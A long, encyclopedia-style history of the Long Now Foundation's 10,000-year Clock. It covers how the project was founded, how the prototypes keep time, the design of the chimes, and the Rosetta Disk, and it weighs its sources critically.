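# Stewart Brand, Danny Hillis and the Long Now Foundation's 10,000-year Clock

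## Hillis's proposal and the founding of Long Now, 1989 to 1998

The Clock of the Long Now, or 10,000-year clock, is a mechanical clock that the American computer designer Danny Hillis proposed in the early 1990s to get people thinking past the year 2000. In 1996 Hillis and a group of friends, led by the writer Stewart Brand, set up a California nonprofit, now the Long Now Foundation in San Francisco, to build the clock and encourage what they called long-term responsibility. Its later projects included a working prototype, a nickel disk of human languages called the Rosetta Disk, and a full-scale clock inside a mountain in West Texas. Amazon founder Jeff Bezos paid for the full-scale clock.

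Most of the founders worked in the computer business or close to it. In 1983 Hillis founded Thinking Machines, whose supercomputer, the Connection Machine, used thousands of processors on one problem at once. Brand started the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a do-it-yourself publication, in 1968 and later co-founded Global Business Network, a firm that helps companies and governments think through possible futures. Brian Eno is an English musician and record producer. Kevin Kelly was executive editor of *Wired*, the technology magazine that published Hillis's proposal. Hillis connected the Clock with his work on computers. *Clock of Ages* (Levy, 1999), a *Newsweek* profile, reports that building a machine with 64,000 processors forced him to think in nanoseconds, and that he came to doubt whether the world needed to go faster.

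### Dating the idea

The year Hillis conceived the Clock is uncertain. 10,000 Year Clock, the website Bezos set up for the project, dates the start of Hillis's work to 1989, as does Longreads' *Chimes at Midnight* (2025), a summary of an essay by Alec Nevala-Lee. Hillis (2019), in *10,000 Years*, gives only "late 1980s, early 1990s". A date of 1986 also circulates, but no statement from Hillis supports it. The best-supported date is 1993, because it rests on a paragraph Hillis wrote that year, which the foundation later printed. Cornwell, in a 1999 article on Brand's book about the project, also writes that the idea was "first aired" in 1993.

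The famous version of Hillis's proposal is an essay in a 1995 special issue of *Wired*. The foundation's old website dates it to February 16, 1995, which cannot be right, because Hillis writes in it about the virologist Jonas Salk's death, which happened that June. Hillis's recollection is also unreliable. In the 2016 recording *The 10,000-year clock*, he recalled first writing the idea down for *Wired*'s "tenth anniversary or something like that", between leaving Thinking Machines and joining Disney. *Wired* was then about two years old, and the 1993 paragraph already existed.

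### The argument of the essay

*The Millennium Clock* (Hillis, 1995) begins with Hillis's childhood in the 1960s, when the year 2000 was comfortably far away. Three decades later people still did not think past 2000, and 2030 seemed too remote to consider. The future they looked ahead to had shrunk from thirty-five years in 1965 to five in 1995. Hillis wrote that the future had been "shrinking one year, per year" for his entire life.

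Hillis gave two causes. The three zeros in the year 2000 made a convenient dividing line between the present and the future. People also felt that something enormous was close. Graphs of population, carbon dioxide, internet addresses and megabytes per dollar seemed to rise toward a vertical line just past the turn of the century. Hillis called this the Singularity, technology writers' term for a point at which change becomes too fast for anyone to see beyond it, so people who expect one have little reason to plan for what comes after.

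Hillis contrasted this with the oak beams of the dining hall at New College, Oxford. When the beams needed replacing in the nineteenth century, he wrote, carpenters used oaks that the builder had planted in 1386 for that purpose. He then proposed a clock that ticks once a year, with a hand that advances once a century and a cuckoo that comes out every millennium for the next 10,000 years.

Most of Hillis's friends assumed that he was joking or having a midlife crisis. Those who liked the idea approached it through their own work. Engineers worried about the power source and entrepreneurs about how the clock would pay for itself, while Brand started thinking about the organization that would look after it. The musician Peter Gabriel wanted the clock to be a garden, with short-lived flowers to count the seasons and sequoias to count the years.

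Hillis thought people were a harder problem than corrosion or power. He reasoned that people scrap unimportant objects for parts, while important objects become symbols and are eventually destroyed. The objects that survive are either large and made of worthless material, like Stonehenge, or lost, like the Dead Sea Scrolls, which lasted two millennia because nobody could find them. Now that the scrolls were in a museum, Hillis gave them two more centuries at most. He concluded that the Clock should be copied and hidden.

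That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the founders' wish, written down soon afterward, for a clock "famous enough to become iconic", since by Hillis's own reasoning fame would endanger it. Hillis's friend Gregory Benford, a physicist and science-fiction writer, told Levy that the Clock was doomed and would break or be destroyed by vandals long before the year 12000.

### The Oxford oaks

Hillis got the oak story from Brand, who got it from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson. *The Beams of New College*, an extract from Brand's book *How Buildings Learn*, gives Bateson's version. In this version, an entomologist finds beetles in the beams, and the college does not know where to get timber of that size. When someone finally consults the college forester, he replies that he had been wondering when they would ask. For five hundred years, in the story, each forester had told the next to leave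 the college's oaks for the hall.

New College gave a different account, which Muffett preserves in *The beams in the roof of New College, Oxford* from a college web page that has since vanished. In 1859 the students told the fellows that the hall roof needed repair. Three years later the senior fellow, on the annual tour of the college's estates, had the largest oaks in two Buckinghamshire woods cut down. The college had owned those woods only since 1441, more than half a century after the date Hillis gave for the planting, and nobody had kept the oaks for the hall. As part of ordinary woodland management, foresters grew hazel and ash between the oaks and cut them for poles every 20 to 25 years, but let the oaks stand for 150 years or more, until they were big enough for major building work.

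The history of the roof makes the legend even harder to believe. According to British History Online's *New College*, the hall got a new roof in 1786 and another, designed by the architect Gilbert Scott, in 1865, so the Victorian carpenters were replacing an eighteenth-century roof rather than a medieval one. Atlas Obscura's *Oak Beams, New College Oxford*, an account produced with the Long Now Foundation, adds that the builders of 1786 used pitch pine, apparently because they could not get large oak, which a grove kept for the hall should have supplied.

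Long Now was slow to give up the story. In *The oak beams*, Rose (2008) noted that the college denied it but insisted that Brand had "chased it all down and verified it". Brand claims much less in his book, where he says he asked the college archivist and the clerk of works whether anyone had planted a new grove for the next time, and they had no idea. By 2016 Hillis allowed in *The Clock of the Long Now*, another of his recorded recollections, that the tale "may be apocryphal". The true version is still an example of long-term care, and arguably a more practical model, because the foresters kept large trees in stock for whoever might need them and did not have to predict the state of one roof five centuries ahead.

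### Salk's question and Teller's advice

Jonas Salk, who had developed a polio vaccine, sat next to Hillis at a dinner shortly before Salk died. Hillis expected him to like the Clock, but Salk told him, "Think about what problem you are trying to solve." Hillis admitted in the *Wired* essay that he had thought of the Clock as an answer but wasn't sure what the question was. He talked on about the shrinking future and the oaks, and Salk said that Hillis wanted to preserve something of himself and should think carefully about what it was. The essay ends with Hillis's reply: "I cannot imagine the future, but I care about it." He wrote that he felt part of a story much longer than his own life and responsible for helping a time of change come out well. His reply gives a motive but does not explain why a clock would help.

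Hillis came closer to an explanation in February 2024, in *Danny Hillis answers frequently asked questions about the 10,000-year clock*. He does not mention Salk there, but he takes up the same challenge by answering why anyone should build such clocks when the world has pressing problems. He says that people have plenty of objects that stretch the imagination backward, such as the pyramids, and almost none that stretch it forward. Science fiction does so only by describing particular futures, whereas a clock leaves the future open. He also believes that people's circle of empathy has widened over the millennia, and that a long view makes this easier to see and to help along. His evidence that the Clock has any such effect comes from conversations. He says he often meets people who tell him that it made them take 10,000 years seriously for the first time. Kelly put a different question of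 Salk's, "Are we being good ancestors?", at the center of his essay *The Clock in the Mountain*, published on The Technium.

The magician Teller suggested that Hillis film a convincing documentary about building and hiding the Clock, and then not build it, since a real clock would spoil the myth if anyone found it. "In a way, Teller is right," Hillis wrote in the essay. He said the only clocks to have truly survived over the long run had done so in books, drawings and stories. His examples were a Chinese water clock and the giant hourglass of Uqbar, an imaginary country in a story by Jorge Luis Borges.

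Hillis has continued to concede most of this. In 2016, in *The story of the Clock of the Long Now*, he called the story probably more important than the physical Clock. He compared the Clock to the Temple in Jewish thought, whose reality outgrew the building, though somebody had to build it first. In the 2024 answers he wrote that many people think the Clock is only a story and are surprised to learn that it is real, and that a real machine ticking in a mountain "adds weight and power to that story". His claim about how people react is plausible, but most of those people will only ever hear about the machine, and a good enough hoax would reach them in the same way.

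### From email to foundation

The discussion began among friends, and the Long Now Foundation's timeline dates the first emails to 1994. Brand argued that if a clock could catch people's attention, some institution like a library should hold that attention by storing important information over the same span of time. In the 2016 recording, Hillis traced the idea of the library to a conversation with Brand. He recalled saying that a clock stands for steady, predictable time and that they also needed something for time that evolves, to which Brand immediately replied, "A library." Brand also told Hillis that he would need a foundation.

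Eno supplied the name "Long Now". The phrase dated from 1979, when he was living in New York and wrote in his diary that he wanted to live in "a Big Here and a Long Now", according to Mail & Guardian's *Time for really long-term plans* (1999). He had noticed that New Yorkers used "here" to mean the room they were in and "now" to mean something like the present week. He used "the long now" to mean a present that included much more of the past and the future.

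According to the foundation, the figure of 10,000 years came from Peter Schwartz, the chairman of Global Business Network. The documents fit that account, since Hillis proposed a large mechanical clock ("think Stonehenge") in his 1993 paragraph without giving a lifespan, and the 10,000 years appear in the 1995 essay. Schwartz reasoned that the last Ice Age ended and farming began about 10,000 years ago, so people should look equally far ahead. In *The Clock of the Long Now*, an interview for the website Edge, Brand (1998) explained that this symmetry depends on counting in "arithmetic time instead of exponential time". If technology kept accelerating, the past and future 10,000 years would be far from equal in the amount of change they contained. Alexander Rose, later the foundation's director, gave a practical reason for not going further. In *Interview with Alexander Rose of the Long Now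 Foundation*, he told Heaney that nothing a person does seems to matter on scales of millions or billions of years, but that 10,000 years is only four hundred generations.

The foundation writes years with five digits, such as 01998 for 1998, because of the same 10,000-year span. In the late 1990s programmers were repairing computers that could not handle the year 2000, and four-digit dates will fail similarly in the year 10000. The Long Now Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the extra zero as a fix for that bug and a reminder of the time scale the staff try to work in.

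Brand incorporated the nonprofit in 1996, in June by his own account, under the name Clock/Library. The friends on the email list became its board and held their first meeting in Sausalito, California. There were nine of them:

| Founding board member | Known at the time for |
|---|---|
| Danny Hillis (co-chair) | Thinking Machines |
| Stewart Brand (co-chair) | *Whole Earth Catalog*, Global Business Network |
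| Kevin Kelly | *Wired* |
| Douglas Carlston | The software company Broderbund |
| Peter Schwartz | Global Business Network |
| Brian Eno | Music and art |
| Paul Saffo | Institute for the Future, a forecasting group |
| Mitchell Kapor | The software company Lotus, Electronic Frontier Foundation |
| Esther Dyson | The computer industry newsletter *Release 1.0* |

Kapor had moved to emeritus status by late 1998, and the foundation's later list of founding board members leaves him out. Its current home page names only Brand, Hillis and Eno as founders.

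At a meeting in Aspen, Colorado, in 1997, Hillis showed the board the first piece of the Clock's mechanism, a device that adds binary numbers mechanically. Clock/Library became the Long Now Foundation that year, and the board hired its first employee, Rose, to manage the Clock project. Smith (2000) describes Rose as an industrial designer and a family friend of Brand's. By the autumn of 1998 Rose was executive director, with two staff and an office in the Presidio, a former army post in San Francisco. The foundation had money for a prototype and about $100,000 more for operating expenses. Brand said that Disney, where Hillis now worked, was paying for Hillis's time, but Levy reported that Disney did not fund the project and only tolerated Hillis's part in it. Both accounts could be true if Disney was only paying his salary.

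Carlston warned the others that the hardest thing to design might be the institution, which would have to look after the Clock and the library for as long as they lasted.

### "A mechanism and a myth"

In a short text that the Long Now Foundation still publishes, the founders wrote that civilization was working itself into a "pathologically short attention span". They thought the causes might be faster technology, markets with short horizons, elections and the distractions of multitasking. They wanted a corrective that would encourage people to take responsibility over centuries at least, and they proposed "both a mechanism and a myth". The mechanism was the Clock, and the myth was what people would make of it after visiting or hearing about it. The text includes no measurements of attention spans and no evidence that a monument can lengthen them.

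The founders hoped the Clock would do for time what photographs of the whole Earth from space had done for the environment. Brand had campaigned for such a photograph in the 1960s, and in the Edge interview he credited the image with setting off the ecology movement, which he dated to 1970. The comparison is weaker than he made it sound, because campaigns against pesticides and pollution were under way before the pictures appeared. A photograph also costs almost nothing to reproduce, while the founders were planning a machine in a remote place.

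The library was meant to give people a use for a longer attention span. The founders suggested that it could maintain scientific studies lasting centuries, or keep a "Responsibility Record" of policy decisions with long-term consequences. They planned to build the Clock/Library first in a city, where people would see it, and then in a desert, where it would last.

Brand made the argument at length in *The Clock of the Long Now*, published in 1999. Progress had become so fast, he wrote, that people now called it "change" and braced themselves against it. He wanted them to recover a sense of *chronos*, the Greek word for time as a continuous background, alongside *kairos*, the moment to seize. He also worried that the most advanced societies were losing their records fastest, because word-processor files only ten years old were already unreadable, while clay and parchment had survived for millennia.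 He saw the library as a backup, an idea he traced to a skydiving accident in which his first parachute failed and his second saved him.

In the chapter *The Singularity*, Brand traces the term to astrophysics, where it refers to the collapse of a giant star into a black hole, and uses it as a metaphor to answer the question "What happens if our technology just keeps accelerating?" In a talk based on the book, reported by The Austin Chronicle, he drew on two rules of thumb. Moore's law holds that the capacity of silicon chips doubles every eighteen months, and Metcalfe's law holds that the power of a network grows as the square of the number of people on it. Brand speculated that if both continued, society would reach a Singularity, where growth becomes infinite in a finite time.

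The two laws alone do not produce infinite growth by a fixed date. A quantity that doubles every eighteen months is still finite on any given date, and its square also grows exponentially, only faster. To reach infinity by a fixed date, the doubling time has to keep getting shorter. If a quantity *x* grows at a rate equal to *x*², for example, then *x* = 1/(*T* − *t*), which grows without limit as the time *t* approaches *T*. Brand's speculation therefore requires the further assumption that each advance brings the next one sooner.

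He was more concerned with how believing that assumption affects people than with whether it is true, so his case for the Clock does not depend on it being true. In the 1998 interview he argued that when the future looks like a black hole, people stop feeling responsible for it. Brand (2004), in *Bruce Sterling The Singularity Your Future as a Black Hole*, wrote that long-term thinking then seems "either impossible or irrelevant". He pointed out that some things are more predictable than others, and that one can say more about farming in a hundred years than about the Web in ten. The Clock was meant to keep the pace of the seasons rather than that of accelerating change.

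The people proposing the Clock had done a good deal to speed up technological change. When Wylie (1999) raised this with Brand in *Millennium Clock takes the long view*, Brand said the project was less "penance" than "balance". Hillis said, in a remark that Longreads quotes, that the Clock would be worth building if it inspired a tenth of Silicon Valley's engineers to spend a tenth of their time on problems that take a long time to solve.

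## The prototypes and how the Clock keeps time, 1997 to 2011

Hillis began the engineering with a list of rules. On its first website the Long Now Foundation published five design principles, which were mainly his work:

- Longevity: with occasional maintenance, the Clock should show the correct time for 10,000 years.
- Maintainability: people with Bronze Age technology should be able to look after it.
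- Transparency: anyone who looks closely should be able to work out how it runs.
- Evolvability: later generations should be able to improve it.
- Scalability: the same design should work at any size, from a tabletop model to a monument.

These principles led to more specific rules, including that the Clock should go slowly, stay clean and dry, withstand earthquakes, include its own manual and not "tempt thieves". *Rethinking Machines* (Standage, 2001), a profile of Hillis for *The Economist*, explains how the principles eliminated most of the obvious designs. Electronics and atomic power did not meet the principles of maintainability and transparency. Tidal or geothermal power might run a monument but not a tabletop model.

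The later design fits poorly with the rules about thieves and Bronze Age technology. Lemley reported in *Time Machine* (*Discover*, 2005) that the Clock could contain no jewels or expensive metals, because looters had robbed so many monuments built to last. Yet Physics Today's *Time for the future* (2012) describes a 110-kilogram titanium pendulum and a sapphire window. Titanium and synthetic sapphire are industrial materials worth far less than gold or gems, but future looters may not know that. The conflict with the Bronze Age rule is greater, because people with Bronze Age tools could clean, wind and restart the machine but could not make another titanium pendulum or ceramic bearing. Asked about upkeep in 2024, Hillis said that the Texas clock needs no lubrication or scheduled maintenance, and that a caretaker can see how a part works and fix it. In practice, he gave up some ease of repair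 for parts that should rarely need it, which is reasonable as long as no important part breaks.

### The first prototype and the orrery

Rose's team started on the first prototype in 1997. Hillis told Lemley that the foundation offered a prototype to whoever funded the next stage of development. The investor Jacqui Safra paid for the first one.

The team chose a torsional pendulum, which twists back and forth instead of swinging, because it moves slowly and causes less wear. In October 1998, according to the Long Now Foundation's workshop log, a test version took 40 seconds per cycle and ran for about a day on a single push. The finished prototype ticks every 30 seconds. Two falling weights drive it, and once an hour a mechanical computer updates the positions of the Sun, Moon and stars on the dial, according to David Rooney, writing as the Science Museum's curator of time. Science Museum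 Group's *First prototype of the "Clock of the Long Now"* lists it as bronze and steel, about 2.7 meters tall and 181 kilograms in weight.

The team finished about an hour before midnight on December 31, 1999, too late to test anything. At midnight the clock struck twice, as it should have. Lemley calls the change to 2000 the most complex date change since 1600, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. But that rule did not affect the date until the end of February, so midnight was an easier test than he suggests. Safra lent the clock to the Science Museum in London, where it went on display in 2000.

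Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, paid for two identical copies of the second prototype, an orrery that the team completed in 2005, and gave one back to the foundation. The foundation describes it as an eight-foot sculpture with the six planets visible without a telescope, Mercury to Saturn. Machinists ground each planet from a suitable stone, such as lapis for the Earth and banded sandstone for Jupiter. A stack of six mechanical binary adders under the planets, one for each, recalculates their positions at noon and midnight.

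### Binary adders and gears

A clock has to convert one regular motion into several others, such as days into months and years. Gears do this with whole numbers of teeth, so they can only approximate an awkward ratio, and over 10,000 years a poor approximation becomes obvious. The Moon goes through its phases in 29.5305882 days. Rounding this to 29.53 would cause an error of only 51 seconds a month, but over the roughly 123,700 lunar months in 10,000 years, the error would grow to 73 days. The Google Patents text of Hillis's patent on the device, *Bit serial mechanical adder*, misprints one digit and gives the month as 29.5303882 days, which would produce an error of about 25 days over the same period.

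Hillis's adder stores a binary number in a row of levers, each set to 0 or 1. A row of fixed pins holds the number to be added. At each tick, a slider passes over both rows, starting with the least significant digit. At each digit, it moves one step for every 1 among the stored digit, the fixed digit and the carry from the previous digit. Its position after these steps sets the lever to its new value and determines whether there is a carry. When the total is too large for the levers to hold, the adder overflows and moves a display, and the remainder stays in the levers.

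An adder with three levers can hold the numbers 0 to 7, so it overflows whenever the total reaches 8. If it adds 3 at each tick, the first eight ticks go like this:

| Tick | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 3 | 6 | 9 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Left in the levers | 3 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Signal | | | yes | | | yes | | yes |

The signals come at ticks 3, 6 and 8, and then the pattern repeats. Each gap is two or three ticks long, but the average is exactly 2⅔ because the remainder carries over, so rounding errors never accumulate.

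The real adders have more levers and so come much closer to the ratio the designer wants. Lemley reports that 28 binary digits give an accuracy of one day in 10,000 years. Twenty-eight digits can hold 2²⁸, or 268,435,456, different values. To signal once every 365.242198 days, an adder should add 1/365.242198 of that total each day, and the nearest whole number is 734,952. Rounding to that number would cause an error of about nine hours after 10,000 years, which is within the accuracy Lemley reports.

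Hillis's supporters also argue that gears lose accuracy as they wear, while a worn pin still represents either 0 or 1. The ratio between two gears depends on their number of teeth, which wear does not change, so Lemley is mistaken in writing that worn gears shrink and therefore turn faster. Worn teeth leave slack, and badly worn ones can slip, as the foundation points out, but slack does not build up with every turn. The better arguments for adders are their precision and the ease of changing a ratio by moving a few pins instead of cutting new gears.

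By 2011 Hillis had apparently gone back to gears for much of this work. His original rules included "Avoid sliding friction (gears)", but in the Long Now Foundation's current list the rule is only to minimize sliding friction. *Time in the 10,000-Year Clock* (Hillis, Seaman and colleagues, 2011), a technical description of the Texas clock, gives gear ratios for its displays but does not explain the change. The ratio for the Moon's phases is accurate to about two hours in 10,000 years, while the ratio for Saturn would put the planet about 40 degrees out of place by the end. However, an undated MIT Alumni Association profile, *Alumnus Designs the Future of Time*, describes a 32-digit binary mechanism for the full-size clock. If the Texas clock does use gears instead, the London prototype tested a calculating system that its successor largely abandoned, which weakens the idea of one design at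 every size.

### A pendulum corrected by the Sun

Hillis considered 22 sources of timing, among them atomic decay, dripping water and human ritual, and rejected each as the sole timekeeper. A pendulum keeps going but drifts. The Sun reaches its highest point on schedule, but clouds can hide it. He therefore decided to combine the two, so that the pendulum counts time every day and the Sun corrects it whenever the sky is clear. Engineers call this arrangement a phase-locked loop.

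For the Texas clock, the team replaced the torsional pendulum with one that swings under gravity and takes ten seconds per cycle. An ordinary pendulum that slow would be about 25 meters long, but Physics Today gives this one's length as three meters. Some of its weight sits above the pivot and partly counteracts the pull of the weight below, a principle the Long Now Foundation demonstrated with a ring-shaped model. A slower pendulum swings fewer times and so wears less, though this one will still complete about 32 billion cycles in 10,000 years.

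Hillis and colleagues distinguish five kinds of time in the Clock:

| Kind of time | How the Clock produces it |
|---|---|
| Pendulum Time | Counts the pendulum's swings and advances one tick every 30 swings, or five minutes |
| Uncorrected Solar Time | Adds the equation of time to Pendulum Time |
| Corrected Solar Time | Adds or subtracts ticks when sunlight reveals an error |
| Displayed Solar Time | Catches up with Corrected Solar Time when a visitor winds the Clock |
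| Orrery Time | Removes the slowing of the Earth's rotation, for the Moon, stars and planets |

The equation of time is necessary because solar noons are not exactly 24 hours apart. The Earth's orbit is an ellipse and its axis is tilted, so during the year a sundial runs up to about a quarter of an hour ahead of or behind a steady clock. Eighteenth-century clockmakers built this correction into a cam, a shaped piece of metal that turns once a year and pushes an arm, the follower, in and out. Their cams repeated the same curve every year, but the Clock's cam is a column whose shape changes from bottom to top. The follower climbs it over 10,000 years, so the correction can change as the Earth's axis slowly wobbles and its rotation slows. According to the Long Now Foundation's *The Equation of Time Cam*, the prototype cam is six inches tall, and the full-size steel one, which the team made in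 2018, is 10.2 inches. The full-size cam has an inch for every thousand years, plus a little extra that gives future engineers about a century to make a replacement.

The cam turns once every 365.2222 days. Hillis and colleagues chose this figure partly because gears can produce it easily and partly because it "makes a beautifully shaped cam". They misprint the gear ratio, 29583/81, as 2958/81, which equals about 36.5.

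The solar synchronizer makes the next correction. One tick comes just before solar noon and another just after it. If sunlight reaches the detector between the two, the Clock is right and the synchronizer does nothing. If the light comes before the first tick, the Clock is slow and the synchronizer adds a tick. If it comes after the second, the Clock is fast and the synchronizer removes one. It removes a tick by waiting five minutes, so that nothing has to run backward. It can make only one such correction a day.

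### A century without sunlight

These rules determine what would happen if volcanic dust, for example, hid the Sun for a hundred years. The pendulum's design target is an accuracy of 0.8 seconds a day. If it meets that target, the Clock would drift at most 292 seconds a year, or about one tick. After a century it would be off by up to about 8 hours, or 97 ticks, and would need about 97 sunny days to recover once the sky cleared.

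The synchronizer can fully correct the Clock only if the error is less than 12 hours. At solar noon, a clock that is 13 hours slow shows the same hour as one that is 11 hours fast, so the synchronizer would move the slow clock toward the wrong noon and leave it showing the right time on the wrong date. At 0.8 seconds a day, the Clock would take about 148 years to drift 12 hours.

### The slowing Earth

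The Earth's rotation is also slowing. Hillis and colleagues assume that the day lengthens by about 1.8 milliseconds a century. After 100 centuries, a day would be 180 milliseconds longer than now, and the average day would have been 90 milliseconds longer. Over 3.65 million days, that adds up to about 329,000 seconds, or 3.8 days. That error would hardly show on the planets, but it would put the Moon visibly in the wrong phase. Orrery Time uses another cam to remove it.

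The prediction itself may be wrong by far more than 3.8 days. The 2011 paper puts the uncertainty in the average length of the day at about 10 parts per million, which over 3.65 million days is 37 days in either direction. Much of this uncertainty depends on ice. Polar ice lies close to the Earth's axis, and when it melts the water spreads toward the equator and slows the rotation, as a spinning skater slows when they hold out their arms. An ice age would have the opposite effect. In 2010 the astrophysicist Michael Busch calculated for Hillis that the complete melting of the Antarctic or Greenland ice sheets could make a difference of 37 days over the Clock's lifetime.

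Hillis got this backward in 2012, when he told Physics Today that melting ice caps would make the Earth spin faster. The paper has the direction right, and later evidence supports it. UC San Diego's *Global Warming Is Influencing Global Timekeeping* reports the geophysicist Duncan Agnew's calculation that melting ice has already slowed the Earth enough to delay by three years the date when timekeepers may need to remove a second from the world's clocks.

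The designers dealt with the uncertainty in two ways. Visitors can adjust the Moon display to match the real Moon, and the Clock records each adjustment, so over the millennia these records would become a scientific record of the Earth's rotation. The sunlight was harder to manage, because in the 2011 design a prism had to direct the noon beam down a 500-foot shaft, and the Sun's height at noon depends on the season. If the day count were off by 37, the prism would point at the wrong part of the sky. The cam that controls the prism therefore sweeps it back and forth across the range of possible heights twelve times a year. The sweep starts narrow and widens as the uncertainty grows.

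### Changes to the solar synchronizer

Hillis's team kept the idea of a noon correction but repeatedly changed the part that detects the Sun. In November 1998 they had a small working model with a long lens that focused a line of light into a slot at noon, in any season. Scientific American's *A Clock for All Time*, reported in 2002, describes a bimetallic strip, which bends when heated because its two metals expand at different rates. In 2005 Lemley described a trapped metal band that buckles. The Long Now Foundation's *Solar Synchronizer* describes an undated prototype with a nickel-titanium wire that moved when sunlight heated it. In the 2011 paper, a beam of sunlight heats a sealed chamber of air, and the rising pressure pushes a piston.

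The more important change appears in a 2016 recording, Web of Stories' *A bell at a tenth of the cost of a normal bell*. Hillis described a large quartz lens that focuses the noon Sun at the summer solstice, and he said that one sunny solstice every 20 or 30 years would be enough. His 2024 answers also place the correction around the summer solstice. The calculation for a sunless century assumed that the Clock could correct itself on any sunny day of the year. With only one five-minute correction each summer, the Clock could barely keep up with a drift of one tick a year and would never make up for a sunless century. Either the pendulum had become much more accurate by 2016 or the synchronizer could make larger corrections.

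### Power and winding

Hillis at first wanted people to power the Clock. On the early website he called human winding his favorite option because it suited the Clock's purpose, and said it "fosters responsibility". The risk was that people would stop coming. By 2005 he planned for temperature or pressure changes to keep the pendulum going and for visitors to move the displays.

In the 2011 design, the temperature difference between day and night lifts a weight that drives the pendulum. Hillis and colleagues write that the Clock could run unattended for as long as 10,000 years. According to Physics Today, the changing temperature makes steel bellows near the surface expand and contract, which lifts five-ton weights in the shaft. The principle was not new, since commercially sold Atmos clocks run on the expansion and contraction of a sealed gas, as a reader pointed out in Physics Today's *A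 brief note on the Long Now clock*. The foundation now claims only that the pendulum can keep ticking for 500 years without human help, driven by sun-heated air that moves a graphite cylinder.

The displays stay still until someone winds them. A visitor first sees the date and time of the previous visit, then turns the winder to advance the Sun, Moon and calendar to the present. This could take a few minutes or many hours, depending on how long ago the last person came. Leaving the displays still saves energy, but Hillis also wanted the Clock to depend on people and yet keep running if neglected. "It rewards attention," he told Lemley. The displays will therefore show the wrong time for most of the Clock's life, although under the principle of longevity they should show the right one.

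### The ten bells

Eno suggested basing the chimes on change-ringing, the English practice of ringing a set of bells in every possible order without repeating one. Ten bells have 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1, or 3,628,800, possible orders. At one a day, they would last about 9,935 years, 65 years short of the Clock's intended life. Eno calls this an "attractive near-coincidence" in the booklet for his 2003 album *January 07003*.

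Eno also wanted the bells to work as a calendar, so that a listener who knew the rule could calculate from their order how many days had passed since the start. He asked Hillis for a suitable algorithm. Hillis replied that he could produce an algorithm for generating all the possible ones, but Eno settled for a single algorithm.

Hillis's method adds the bells to the sequence one at a time. The second bell can come before or after the first, giving two possible orders. The third can go before, between or after those two, giving six, and the fourth has four possible places in each of the six. The mechanism has a wheel for each bell that records its place. The second bell's wheel has two positions, the third's has three, and so on up to ten. Every day the wheels advance to a new combination, rather like a car's odometer. Eno used the method to work out what the bells would play in January 7003,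 about halfway through the Clock's life, and recorded the result.

The first prototype could strike, but it had no mechanism for these sequences. The team completed a prototype chime generator in 2006. In 2008 it built the first full-size part of the Texas clock, an eight-foot Geneva wheel, which turns continuous rotation into separate steps. The Long Now Foundation's *Clock Chime Mechanism* describes a full set of twenty stainless steel wheels that run on ceramic bearings.

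Hillis also invented a cheaper kind of bell. Lowering a bell's pitch by an octave normally means doubling all its dimensions, which makes it eight times as heavy and, by his estimate, ten times as expensive. He tuned a smaller bell so that the frequencies of its overtones were all multiples of a lower note's frequency. A listener hears 440, 660 and 880 vibrations a second together as a note of 220, which the bell does not produce. Several bell makers told him it would not work, but one in Australia agreed to try and succeeded.

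The foundation has described the sequence in two different ways. Eno's calendar works only if the sequence changes every day, whether or not the bells ring. On its current page, the foundation promises a different sequence for every day that someone visits. If the wheels advance only on those days, the sequences will last far longer than 10,000 years, but nobody will be able to tell the date from them.

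## The Rosetta Disk and the foundation's other work, 1998 to 2026

The foundation pursued the library half of the Clock/Library plan through separate projects rather than as a single institution, beginning with *Time & Bits*, a 1998 conference on digital preservation held with the Getty Information Institute. Reading a digital file requires a drive that fits the disk or tape, a program that can open the format and a computer that can run the program, and manufacturers replace all of these every few years. Brand (1999), in *Escaping the Digital Dark Age*, put the life of magnetic tape and CD-ROMs at ten years and the "half-life of data" at about five. At that rate, one file in sixteen would still be readable after twenty years, and about one in a million after a century.

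Brand overstated the losses. He listed Landsat data from the 1960s, though the first Landsat satellite launched in 1972. He also listed WordStar files from early home computers. People can now open these with emulators, which are programs that imitate old machines. But an emulator only helps if somebody copied the files before the disks decayed, so digital records still need continual care.

Long Now's *Very Long Term Backup*, an account from 2008, estimates that good paper can easily last 1,000 years, but a printout of the web would fill several aircraft hangars. At the conference, Brewster Kahle of the Internet Archive suggested a technique that Los Alamos National Laboratory had developed and a company called Norsam Technologies was selling. Norsam promised to etch 350,000 pages onto a three-inch nickel disk that would last between 2,000 and 10,000 years.

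The foundation then needed something to put on the disk. On a trip to an archaeological site in the American Southwest, the group came up with the idea of a modern Rosetta Stone, a backup of human languages. Carlston suggested the book of Genesis as the common text, assuming that translators had already put it into every language. The work took eight years, though the foundation had expected it to take one.

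### How the Rosetta Disk works

Norsam etches images of the pages into silicon and deposits nickel on top to make a nickel cast. According to The Rosetta Project, the text on the cast stands about 100 nanometers above the surface. Record companies make the metal stampers for vinyl records in a similar way. Nickel suits the job because it reproduces very fine detail and resists corrosion. The Rosetta Project's *Rosetta Collection* cites tests at Los Alamos as evidence that such a disk could "arguably" stay legible through extreme conditions. However, nobody can test a disk for thousands of years, and the lower end of Norsam's estimate is a fifth of the Clock's intended life.

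The finished disk has about 13,500 pages on some 1,500 languages. The Rosetta Project's *Concept* gives the page width as 0.5 millimeters, while the project's home page gives 0.4. The foundation's descriptions of the magnification needed range from 500 to 750 times, and the inscription on the disk recommends 1,000. At 500 times, a page 0.4 millimeters wide would look 20 centimeters wide, about the width of office paper, so 500 times should be enough. Norsam's original promise of 350,000 pages on one side was less realistic, because each page would have to be little more than a tenth of a millimeter wide, with letters close to the limit of what a light microscope can show.

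Because each page is a picture, a reader needs a microscope but no computer or knowledge of a file format. But nobody can search the text. The designers partly compensated by printing each language's standard code in a machine-readable typeface, so that a computerized microscope could navigate the disk.

The other side of the disk is titanium and explains what the object is. A message in eight major languages spirals inward, shrinking from a readable size until it is too small to see, which should suggest to a finder that there is more to magnify. The disk sits inside a four-inch sphere, whose glass upper half magnifies six times. A steel ribbon in the lower half has room for successive owners to engrave their names.

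### Why the texts are parallel

The Rosetta Stone carries the same decree in Greek, hieroglyphs and an everyday Egyptian script. Scholars who knew Greek looked for the hieroglyphs that matched royal names such as Ptolemy, worked out the sounds of those signs and used them to read other words.

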